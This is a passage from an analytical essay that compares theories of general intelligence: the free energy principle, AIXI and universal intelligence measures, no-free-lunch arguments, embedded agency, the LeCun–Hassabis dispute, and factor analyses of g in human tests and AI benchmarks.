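By Kitcher's standard, the principle does well at covering many conclusions with one pattern, but badly on stringency. According to the review, the priors "can incorporate any cost function". A theorist can therefore explain why woodlice seek damp places by giving them a prior for damp, and why a desert beetle avoids them by giving it a prior for dry. She still has to find out what each animal prefers, and has only relabelled that preference as an expectation instead of a reward. Physicists, by contrast, apply the same laws of mechanics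 to every gas.

The principle would unify much more, in Friedman's sense, if researchers could measure a prior in one setting and use it in another without adjustment. For example, they might use a person's visual illusions to estimate how strongly she expects objects to move slowly, and then predict how she will reach for a moving ball. Some of the theories in the table have made predictions about as specific as this. Friston notes that efficient coding has been extremely good at predicting what individual neurons in the visual system respond to. But those predictions depend on assumptions about the causes of sensations, mainly that they are independent and that only a few act at once, and the free energy principle alone does not imply these assumptions.

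### Can anyone test it?

Byrnes, in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and says that its supporters agree. He means that it follows logically from the premise that a thing maintains itself, so no experiment could contradict it. The same is true of any mathematical theorem, and some theorems are very useful. Noether's theorem, for instance, connects each symmetry in the laws of physics with a quantity that stays constant, and physicists who try to do without it soon end up proving it again. Byrnes objects that people who work without the free energy principle don't rediscover it in this way. He says that every claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without it.

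Friston seems to accept the point about falsification. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) cites him as treating the principle as a mathematical construct, for which falsifiability is not a clear goal. Defenders of the principle say that the tests come later, when scientists have used it to build a theory. Roman Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) quotes at length from Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues, who also compare the principle to Noether's theorem. In their account, scientists use a principle to derive equations for how a system changes, then link the terms in those equations to things they can measure, which gives them a theory that evidence can support or undermine.

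The usual candidate for such a theory is active inference, which adds an account of how a system chooses what to do. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) summarises a version in which a system's internal states minimise free energy for past and present observations, while its actions minimise the free energy it expects in future. Leventov defends both the principle and active inference, but he finds the step from the first to the second unconvincing. He prefers to treat active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it. If he is right, a successful test of active inference would provide little support for the principle.

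Similarly, a description can fit a system's behaviour without saying what happens inside it. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* gives the careful version of the claim, which is that if a system keeps its structure over time, someone can model it *as if* it minimised free energy. A woodlouse might end up in damp places simply because moisture slows its legs. A scientist could still describe it as minimising surprise, but nothing in the animal would correspond to the 0.8 in the example above. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) makes the general point that surprise can equal the lowest possible free energy in a system that does no Bayesian inference.

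Active inference makes bolder claims than the principle, but it too can be hard to test. Some of the critics cited in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* think active inference's predictions differ too little from those of other theories. One reason is its breadth. Leventov points out that it includes a standard form of reinforcement learning as a special case, for systems with no random noise in their observations or internal workings. He sees this as an advantage, since a theorist studying a lizard doesn't have to decide which of the two theories fits it. But the overlap also makes the theories harder to tell apart by experiment, because a test can only distinguish them where their predictions differ.

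Leventov's main evidence is an experiment called DishBrain, which Kagan and colleagues published in 2022. They grew human and rodent neurons on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simulation of the video game Pong. Using ideas from active inference, they gave the neurons feedback about the results of their activity, and saw apparent learning within five minutes that did not occur in the control conditions. Leventov thinks this would be hard to explain without the free energy principle or active inference. That claim is probably too strong, because many theories imply that neurons will adjust to structured feedback. The experiment favours active inference only over theories that predict no learning, or a different kind.

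*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) offers a better example of a risky prediction. It treats quick rules of thumb as active inference under uncertainty about how reliable the evidence is, and predicts that instructions to reason will make performance worse under this kind of uncertainty. Under criteria set in advance, the prediction would fail if the data showed with more than 95% probability that the instructions do no harm, or if the harm were real but less than three percentage points. Harm between three and six points would be inconclusive. But even a clear failure would count only against this theory of rules of thumb, because someone could write another model that fits the results, and it would minimise free energy too.

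### What fits bacteria and people alike

Byrnes's second objection is that the principle applies equally to bacteria and to people. He wants to know, for example, what the striatum does in the human brain, how curiosity works, and what signals one area of the cortex sends to the midbrain. A principle that also applies to bacteria, which have no striatum, will not answer these questions. In his extreme case, an organism that evolved in a completely uniform environment might learn nothing, but the principle would still apply to it. The principle therefore does not imply that brains learn models of the world.

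A commenter replied that the same argument would count against Hamiltonian mechanics, a very general way of writing the laws of motion, because it applies to both atoms and stars. Byrnes answered that nobody claims that stars burn hydrogen "as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics". They burn it because of particular facts about stars. This seems right, and it applies to much of the free-energy literature. When a theorist writes that a brain does something to minimise free energy, the interesting part is usually an extra assumption about that brain.

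A general framework can be useful. Leventov argues that it provides common terms for comparing very different systems, including ones whose design nobody knows yet. *A preposterous principle?* compares the free-energy principle's universal scope with that of the theory of evolution, which also covers bacteria and people. The comparison is helpful, but biologists explain particular traits by combining natural selection with many detailed facts about inheritance, populations and habitats. Free-energy theorists lack the equally detailed facts they need about priors and generative models.

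*A preposterous principle?* also describes a more limited view, that evolution may have given the brain something like a mechanism for testing hypotheses, alongside many other mechanisms that work differently. Byrnes holds a view of this kind. He thinks that the cortex, together with the thalamus, predicts upcoming sensory input and learns from its errors. He calls this a substantive hypothesis, which might turn out to be false. But he rejects a single theory of the whole brain that also covers, say, the brainstem circuit that regulates the heart.

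### Mechanisms and boundaries

The philosophers Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright have questioned how a principle like this relates to the mechanisms that biologists look for. A mechanism has parts that do different things, and two systems that minimise the same quantity may have very different parts. Byrnes gives perception and action as an example. When a prediction about the senses fails, the brain immediately receives the input it should have predicted and can correct its model in detail. When an action turns out badly, the brain doesn't find out which other action would have been better, so it has to try alternatives and compare the results. One equation can cover both cases, but the brain needs at least partly different algorithms.

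Leventov agrees that the algorithms are usually separate but replies that we should also study what they do together. He compares the brain to a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other, one producing fake images and the other learning to detect them. Anyone who studied only one would miss how the pair behaves. This is a fair reply to the charge that a unified view is useless, but it does not explain how either algorithm works.

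Byrnes also doubts that the unified view is the easiest one to reason with, even for very simple systems. In the language of active inference, a thermostat "predicts" that the room will stay at a constant temperature and uses the heater to make the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the thermostat's spring is a bit sticky, or if two thermostats both have to switch on before the heater does. He bets that people who think of the thermostat as an ordinary feedback device will answer easily, and that those who think of it as making predictions will struggle. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to do. Leventov replies that control theory works well for devices that engineers design, but may not be enough for systems that people grow or train, such as brains and neural networks. He may be right, but that would not show that active inference works better for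 those systems.

Critics also object to how the principle separates a system from its surroundings, which relies on a statistical idea called a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables between the inside of the system and the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside. For the woodlouse, the blanket would be its sensors and legs, assuming that the ground affects its nerves only through the sensors and its nerves affect the ground only through the legs.

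Real animals do not fit this perfectly. Cold ground slows a woodlouse's nerves without acting through any sensor. A modeller could fix this by adding the shell's temperature to the blanket, but then the boundary depends on which variables she chose to include. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected that Friston and his followers treat a boundary in a statistical model as if it were a boundary in nature. Gomez-Marin agrees in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, and warns that trying to understand everything in principle may leave people unable to explain anything in practice.

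A defender can reply that every theory of agents has to draw this line somewhere. In reinforcement learning, the engineer usually just decides what counts as a sensor and what counts as an action, whereas the free energy principle at least provides a definition. But if that definition gives different answers for different choices of variables, someone still has to decide which variables to use. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* reports that critics and defenders are still arguing about other technical questions too, including whether the random motion of a physical system can amount to inference.

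### Is this a theory at Marr's top level?

Free-energy minimisation can go at Marr's top level, as Jurjako proposed, but it only partly answers the question of what a mind computes and why. In Marr's example of a cash register, we could say that the register minimises its surprise about bills, but this doesn't tell us what it computes until we know which bills its model makes probable. The register adds if the model gives a high probability to totals that equal the sum of the prices, and multiplies if it favours their product. To find out which, we have to look at what shoppers and shopkeepers regard as a correct bill, as Marr did. Similarly, a theorist who writes a generative model for depth vision has to state what surfaces are like and how they produce two slightly different images. That is most of the work Marr wanted done at the top level, and minimising free energy is then a general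 method for using the model.

Theorists disagree about how many generative models a theory of the mind needs. Friston hopes for one large model, with connected layers for everything from edges to plans. A follower of Marr would expect to need separate models for vision, speech and planning. Leventov also doubts the single model, because he thinks most minds cannot combine all their beliefs into one consistent set of probabilities. He calls active inference "doomed" in its current form as a general theory of agency, but still expects it to be useful, as Newtonian mechanics is.

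Friston's theory also divides the brain into many parts. In his account of the cortex, each area sends predictions down to the area below and receives prediction errors back from it. Within an area, some neurons encode what the brain expects and others encode the errors. An area communicates directly only with its neighbours in the hierarchy. Researchers can test these claims about the parts by recording from the neurons. At the end of his review, Friston wrote that if the arguments for the principle hold, the real challenge is to understand how it shows up in the brain, including what specific neurons and small circuits do.

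## Is there an ideal form of reasoning that capable minds approach?

To apply the free energy principle, a theorist must work out which model of the world each animal uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, seems to avoid this problem because it uses every model that a computer could run. If AIXI describes ideal reasoning, then woodlice, people and AI programs may all be rough approximations of it, and a researcher could explain much about each one by finding where it falls short of AIXI.

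*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains how the agent AIXI works. At each step the agent acts, and its environment sends back an observation and a reward. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment, meaning every one that some program could simulate. It rules out environments that its observations contradict. At every step it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, including later rewards.

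The starting probabilities favour simple environments. The theorist picks a general-purpose computer in advance, called the reference machine. An environment's complexity K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on that machine. The environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves it.

For example, suppose the agent has two levers and only three environments are possible. In the first, with a complexity of 2 bits, the left lever always gives a reward. In the second, with 3 bits, the right lever always does. In the third, with 5 bits, the left lever gives a reward on the first pull and the right lever does from then on. The weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of 8 to 4 to 1. The agent pulls the left lever, which has a 9 in 13 chance of giving a reward. If it does, the second environment is ruled out and the first is still eight times as probable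 as the third, so the agent pulls left again. If the second pull gives no reward, only the third environment remains, and the agent switches permanently to the right lever.

Shane Legg and Hutter turned this ideal into a scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a definition of intelligence that was formal and objective, and that covered people as well as very different machines. The score of an agent π is

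Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent scores well by succeeding in many environments, especially simple ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score, since it maximises expected reward using the same weights.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as only asymptotically computable, which means that a program can keep improving its estimate but never reach a final answer. Legg and Veness admit that this makes a practical test hard to build.

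### Who decides what is simple?

A larger problem is that complexity depends on the reference machine. Suppose there are just two environments, and agent P does well in the first while agent Q does well in the second. One reference machine gives the environments weights of 1/2 and 1/4, and another swaps those weights.

| | First environment | Second environment | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
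|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.275 |
| Agent Q | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

P is more intelligent on the first machine and Q on the second. P's lead is always 0.7 times the difference between the two weights, so the ranking depends only on which environment has the shorter program. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the full measure has this problem too.

A defender can reply that switching between any two reference machines changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program for one will run on the other with a translator added. But a translator might take 1,000 bits, so the weights could differ by a factor of 2^1000, and in the example a single bit was enough to reverse the ranking.

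The fixed number of bits matters less for prediction than for action. A forecaster who starts with odd weights keeps receiving data whatever she believes, so she eventually corrects her predictions, but an agent may never take the action that would show its beliefs are wrong. Suppose the reference machine's shortest program simulates a world in which the left lever gives a small reward and the right lever ends all reward forever. AIXI would pull the left lever every time and never discover that the right one was harmless and gave twice the reward.

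If one agent does better than another in every environment, it ranks higher whatever the weights. This may be true of a person compared with a woodlouse, although the woodlouse might be better at finding damp places. It is not true of systems with different strengths, which are the ones people argue about, so their ranking can depend on the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about arbitrary weights therefore applies even to the most mathematical scale available.

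Legg and Hutter justified their weights with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to simplicity that determines the weights and therefore the scores.

### No free lunch

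In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, they proved that every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A small guessing game illustrates the idea. A player sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. Always repeating the second digit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and always guessing the opposite is right for the other four strings. Every other rule also gets four of the eight possible strings right, because either digit can follow each opening pair and the guess matches only one of them.

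This assumes that all eight strings are equally likely. If 000 and 111 each come up 30% of the time, and the other six share the remaining 40%, the first player is right about 73% of the time and the second about 27%. The usual reply to people who use the theorems to argue against general intelligence is that the real world, like this second game, has regularities that a reasoner can exploit.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an online essay that its author describes as exploratory, treats this as a matter of degree. The author expects a single method to work more widely when there is more regularity to exploit. A commenter pointed out that regularity may not be enough. A landscape that is flat except for a hundred tall spikes is highly regular, but a climber still has to find each spike separately.

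Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorems against Legg and Hutter's definition, which they mark "Not Feasible". They argue that a system with finite energy cannot be good at an infinite number of tasks, since the energy available for each task would approach zero. This would hold if every task counted equally, but Legg and Hutter's weights add up to no more than 1, so some finite number of environments accounts for 99% of the total. An agent could get a high score by doing well in those, though there may still be far too many of them for any real machine. A learner can also wait to see which tasks turn up instead of dividing its energy among all of them in advance.

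The weights therefore keep the no-free-lunch theorems from applying to the definition, but they also depend on the reference machine. Any general measure of reasoning requires an assumption about which worlds are likely.

### Reasoning from inside the world

AIXI is also a poor model of any real agent because it is not part of the world it acts on. It is uncomputable, while all the environments it considers are computable, so none of them can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change his brain. Real agents are more like Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate model of it, and she is made of parts that can break or that she might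 alter.

It is hard to say how Emmy should reason. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of what it will get from each choice, takes the better one if it finds a proof, and otherwise takes the $10. Now consider the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the program proved this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition never happens. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

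People don't make this mistake, but Demski and Garrabrant don't know of a general theory that explains how to avoid it. Alexei has a well-defined ideal to approach, but nobody has yet written one down for agents in Emmy's position, which include every real mind.

### Momentum or fitness?

There could still be a simple theory of limited minds. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of its more basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the animal and its environment.

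Ngo called the momentum view "realism about rationality". On this view, it is natural to expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, an ideal theory of decisions, and one correct degree of belief for any given evidence. He was sceptical, partly because the intelligence of people, animals and neural networks is so messy. He did not count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, for the same reason that he would not call physics a simple theory of biology. He accepted that people's success at tasks they never evolved for gives realism some support. But an animal can also thrive in a new habitat, and this doesn't make fitness any easier to put into an equation.

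Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI, replied that messy examples are compatible with a simple theory. We expect fairly simple physics to tell us which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely, but we don't expect a short equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among those on all the planets. In Kosoy's analogy, a human brain is also one arbitrary example, and a theory of intelligence would cover all possible minds. Kosoy added that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, because people use it to find the laws of physics, and concluded that a simple theory of rationality has to exist.

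Another participant objected that good algorithms are often complicated. The method students learn for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows and n columns. Faster methods take about n^2.8 steps or fewer, and they get harder to describe as they get faster. Kosoy replied that either some simple algorithm for intelligence is close to the best, or there is a series of better and better algorithms that are increasingly complicated and hard to find. In both cases, a theory could define intelligence and predict how much of it a given amount of complexity and computing power can provide.

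This answer seems right to me as a defence of theory. But many realists also want a theory to make individual minds easy to understand, and one that explains why the best minds have to be complicated would not do that.

Demski, who worked on such theories at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, thought Ngo had asked the wrong question. He considered rationality closer to fitness than to momentum, but did not think the distinction mattered much. Although fitness may be a loose concept, biologists still needed the theory of evolution to explain why animals have so much in common. Similarly, researchers who see similarities across minds should want a theory to explain them, even if its central concept is loose.

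By 2020 Ngo had restated his view in response. He now separated the question of how intelligence functions from that of what it is. Engineers understood how electricity functions, in terms of voltage, current and resistance, before anyone knew that it was a flow of electrons. Knowing what it is helps with cases that remain puzzling when we know only how it functions. Ngo still objected to studying intelligence by imagining a perfect form of it. One animal can be fitter than another, but the idea of a perfectly fit animal makes no sense, and he suspected the same of perfect rationality. He expected researchers to find out what intelligence is by studying how it functions.

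Demski partly agreed, but said that much of his field's work starts from ideal rationality to make it practical. He pointed out that probability theory began as an idealised treatment of gambling and became useful to statisticians and to people making ordinary decisions. The example supports his view well, because the ideal was useful long before anyone had a theory of brains. But it supports using idealised rules for particular problems more than a single ideal for whole minds.

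Ngo later commented that his position had changed "dramatically" and that he now basically endorses something very close to the realism he had criticised. He also thinks that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He added that he would have to reread his original post to say exactly how close his view now is. When someone asked for a full explanation, he could only link to the closest thing he had written. Without that explanation, his change of mind is weak evidence for realism.

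### Handaxes and reactors

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, MIRI argues that intelligence follows understandable principles. The piece is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its best argument is that more or less the same genes that allowed people to chip handaxes also allowed them to invent farming, guns and nuclear reactors. Bees, by contrast, have brains specialised for hives and cannot build dams. If human brains had also needed a separate specialised region for every task, nobody could have built a reactor before evolving a region for it. MIRI concludes that human genes must exploit some pattern that recurs across all these tasks, and that scientists could therefore discover it.

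MIRI also argues from existing science. It was once hard to say why Maxwell's equations are a simpler explanation of electricity than "a witch did it". According to MIRI, computer scientists have answered this by measuring the length of the program needed to express each hypothesis. This answer is less complete than MIRI suggests, because program length depends on the programming language, and "a witch did it" would be the shorter program in a language with a built-in instruction for witches. Enough data would still favour Maxwell's equations, because they predict particular measurements and the witch explanation does not.

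The argument is about intelligence in general, and MIRI does not claim that every intelligent system is easy to understand. It compares intelligence to fire. Chemists understand combustion, but they cannot say which splinter of a log will become the first ember to float away. MIRI accepts that large language models may have no short, complete description, since the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread across a thousand places.

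*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* offers a different explanation of how one species could make both handaxes and reactors. Its author contrasts a compact general intelligence, which would use one efficient method for every kind of real-world problem, with an ensemble of many narrow optimisers, each good at one kind. The author thinks people look more like an ensemble. Some people with brain damage can no longer tell faces apart but can still recognise objects, and a few can recognise faces but not objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The author argues that a fully general system for recognising faces would not narrow in this way.

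As with Warrington's patients, contrasts between kinds of brain damage do not prove that the brain has a separate system for each task. The evidence from babies arguably favours a general learning system, because such a system would probably also get better at human faces and neglect other kinds if it saw mostly human ones. Findings from people born blind point in the same direction, since the part of their brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille.

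A commenter on the essay improved the argument by dividing the possibilities into three:

- A simple mind applies one process to every task, without adapting itself.
- An adaptable mind needs a special process for each kind of task, but can create new ones as required.
- A fixed ensemble has a set of special processes and can do little beyond them.

The essay's author replied that the ensemble in the essay was meant to be the adaptable kind. This brings the essay much closer to MIRI. Someone who learns chess, then the piano, then reactor design may build a different set of circuits for each, but the process that builds them is the same, and it could be the pattern that MIRI has in mind. The handaxe argument is good evidence against a fixed ensemble and says little about the choice between the other two. (It also gives individual brains too much credit, since no person invented the reactor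 without centuries of other people's physics.)

How far an improvement spreads remains in dispute. The essay's author thinks that a better learning process helps a mind learn new subjects faster without making it more accurate at subjects it already knows. If so, AI progress would have to come at least partly one subject at a time, and a system would not suddenly become better at everything. The commenter expected wider benefits from improving whatever the special processes have in common. The general factor in human test scores is relevant to this question but cannot settle it for machines.

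### LeCun and Hassabis

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had much the same argument in public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people are under an illusion when they seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot remember enough positions to search the possible moves. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

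Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise to some extent. He meant that a general system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models are approximately such systems. He found it more impressive that people who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess at all.

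LeCun, Goldfeder and their colleagues replied in their February 2026 paper on specialisation. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel general because they cannot see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and other animals can navigate by echo far better than people can.

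Both sides rely on a definition that makes their conclusion too easy. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could learn anything computable by trying every program in turn, yet nobody would call it generally intelligent. The other side's definition counts all possible problems, most of which are not worth solving. There are 2^1024 ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs, and fewer than one in a thousand of them has a description even eleven bits shorter than the full list of answers. The rest have almost no pattern to learn, so a mind loses very little by failing at them.

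The chess example also confuses how well people do something with how many things they can do. A decathlete loses to the specialists in most events but is still a good all-round athlete. Goldfeder and colleagues would probably answer that people chose the ten events, and this is their strongest point. We tend to define generality by listing things that people can do, so it is unsurprising that people meet the definition.

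They argue that specialists outperform generalists when resources are limited. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on that one task, and training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete. They doubt that one AI will be the best at both predicting protein shapes and folding laundry, unless it has specialised parts inside. Their position paper reports no new experiment on this. They accept that tasks with a shared structure can help one another, so the advantage of specialising depends on how much structure real tasks share.

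Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of general intelligence. They define it as the ability to learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. But a single measure of speed requires a list of tasks and a decision about how much each one counts, as Legg and Hutter's score does. The paper restricts the list to tasks with "utility" but does not define the word.

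The two men disagree less about current systems than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 each said, in separate remarks, that today's large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis is more optimistic about what comes next. The Decoder reports that he said later that year, at Google's annual developer conference, that artificial general intelligence was possible within five years.

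On the podcast, LeCun also offered a unifying idea, that intelligence is about predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. That would apply to a cat, a chess program and a physicist, even if no scale could rank them. In his paper, he accordingly recommends that AI systems learn predictive models of the world, but he rejects the idea that any one architecture will be enough.

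## Do test scores show one ability or many?

Psychologists have mostly looked for general intelligence in test results instead of trying to define an ideal reasoner. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that one general ability, *g*, contributed to performance on all the tests. The pattern has held up well. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between a wide range of mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50 and cites similar findings in orangutans, dogs and deer.

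A correlation of 1 means that two tests place people in the same relative positions, and 0 means that one score is no guide to the other. A correlation of 0.5 is a fairly loose link. At that level, if scores follow a bell curve, the person who scores higher on the first test scores lower on the second in a third of all pairs of people.

### From correlations to a general factor

Suppose a psychologist gives a large group of people four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at exactly 0.5.

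| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Memory | Rotating shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rotating shapes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

She rescales the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes 4 in total. Then she finds the weighted sum of the four scores that captures the most variance, called the first principal component. The four tests are interchangeable here, so they get equal weights. Multiplying the table by the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 in every row, so the result is the same weights multiplied by 2.5. This 2.5 is the component's eigenvalue, the amount of variance it captures. The first component therefore captures 2.5 of the 4, or 62.5%. The other three components have eigenvalues of 0.5, so each captures 12.5%.

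Factor analysis, a close relative of this method, assumes that each score comes partly from a shared factor and partly from something specific to the test. In this example the shared factor would account for half the variance in each test, so a factor analyst would report 50% instead of 62.5%. Researchers have used both methods on AI models, so the percentages they report are hard to compare.

### Different causes, same correlations

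Spearman's explanation fits the table. If each score is the sum of one general ability and a skill that only that test needs, and the two vary equally, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5.

Ten unrelated processes can produce the same table. Suppose six of them each contribute to a different pair of the four tests, and the other four each contribute to a different set of three. Each test then uses six processes and shares three of them with any other test, so if all the processes matter equally, every correlation is 3/6 = 0.5. No process contributes to all four tests, and nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to *g*. Godfrey Thomson made a similar argument in 1916.

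In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary gets more out of arithmetic lessons. In a simple version where all the links are equally strong, each ability ends up at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + m × (sum of the other abilities)

where Kᵢ is the level it would have reached by itself and m is the strength of the help. If the four values of K are unrelated and m is 0.16, the final abilities correlate at about 0.5.

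All three minds give the psychologist the same table, so the first component accounts for 62.5% of the variance in each case. A large first component is good evidence that the scores have a simple pattern, but it does not show that the pattern has a single cause.

Kovacs and Conway developed Thomson's idea in their 2016 process overlap theory. They argue that many tests draw both on processes specific to words or shapes and on shared executive processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. Someone who loses track halfway through a problem gets it wrong however good her vocabulary is, so a weakness in these executive processes lowers her scores on many tests.

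In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Supporters of mutualism and process overlap accept some form of psychometric *g* but reject psychological *g*. Oldenburg and colleagues see their own division between realists and pluralists in this old argument. Realists treat *g* as a real capacity, while pluralists treat it as a useful construct.

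Experiments could in principle separate these theories. If mutualism is right, a gain in one ability should lead to later gains in others, and the correlations should grow stronger as children develop. If process overlap is right, the correlations should be strongest among tests that put heavy demands on executive processes, and weaker among people whose executive processes rarely fail. If there is one underlying ability, improving it should raise all the scores, especially on the tests most closely tied to *g*, while practice at one specific skill should not improve the others. Schooling is hard to use as a test of these predictions because a year of school changes many things about a child at once.

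Whatever causes it, *g* is a stable measure in people. Krakauer cites a finding that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about arbitrary weights therefore has little force for people, though it could still hold for machines.

### Factor analyses of AI models

Researchers have repeated the exercise with AI models instead of people, using benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) instead of mental tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), including the Conway of process overlap theory, did this for models of the GPT-3 era in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. Ilić and Gignac used models from a public leaderboard, as did Ruan and colleagues (2024). Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a much larger set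 from a later version of that leaderboard, while Krakauer focused on major releases. Two other recent studies are *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *AGC-Bench* (2026), which is about creativity. The figures below for Ruan and colleagues come from Kearns.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
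| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | First component about 80%, first three together 96.7% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor 66%, plus a smaller factor for reading and knowledge |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Largest of five factors: 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
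| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | One factor: 81.5% |

Most of these figures are well above the 40 to 50% that Ilić and Gignac give for people, but that doesn't mean the models are more intelligent than people, or even intelligent. A group of very weak models could also have a strong general factor if the ones that did slightly better on one test also did slightly better on the rest.

Burnell and colleagues are the exception because they found three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. Their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly, which they expected with only 29 AI models. The three factors correlated with one another, between 0.22 and 0.51, so a psychologist might well put a general factor above them, as the standard theory of human abilities does. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes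 the conflict between findings of one factor and three to studies that do not meet the conditions for factor analysis. One condition is a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to assemble.

The number of factors also depends on how researchers score the tests. Kearns found the dominant factor using raw percentages. Two large factors, at 41% and 37%, replaced it when the scale was stretched near the top and bottom, where raw scores bunch together. Kearns presents the loss of the dominant factor as a benefit of accounting for each model's size, but the new scale alone produces the split.

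A single strong factor can also be interpreted in two ways. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats it partly as a fault in the tests, since ten benchmarks that all measure the same thing are not much better than one. *AGC-Bench* treats its factor as a creative ability. That factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variance after the study controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This counts against the view that one reasoning ability explains everything, because controlling for it should have removed most of the pattern. But the remaining factor could reflect something other than creativity that the better models have in common, such as more training.

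### One number for a model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, makes practical use of the general factor. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score, so that people can compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as

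score = σ(α(C − D))

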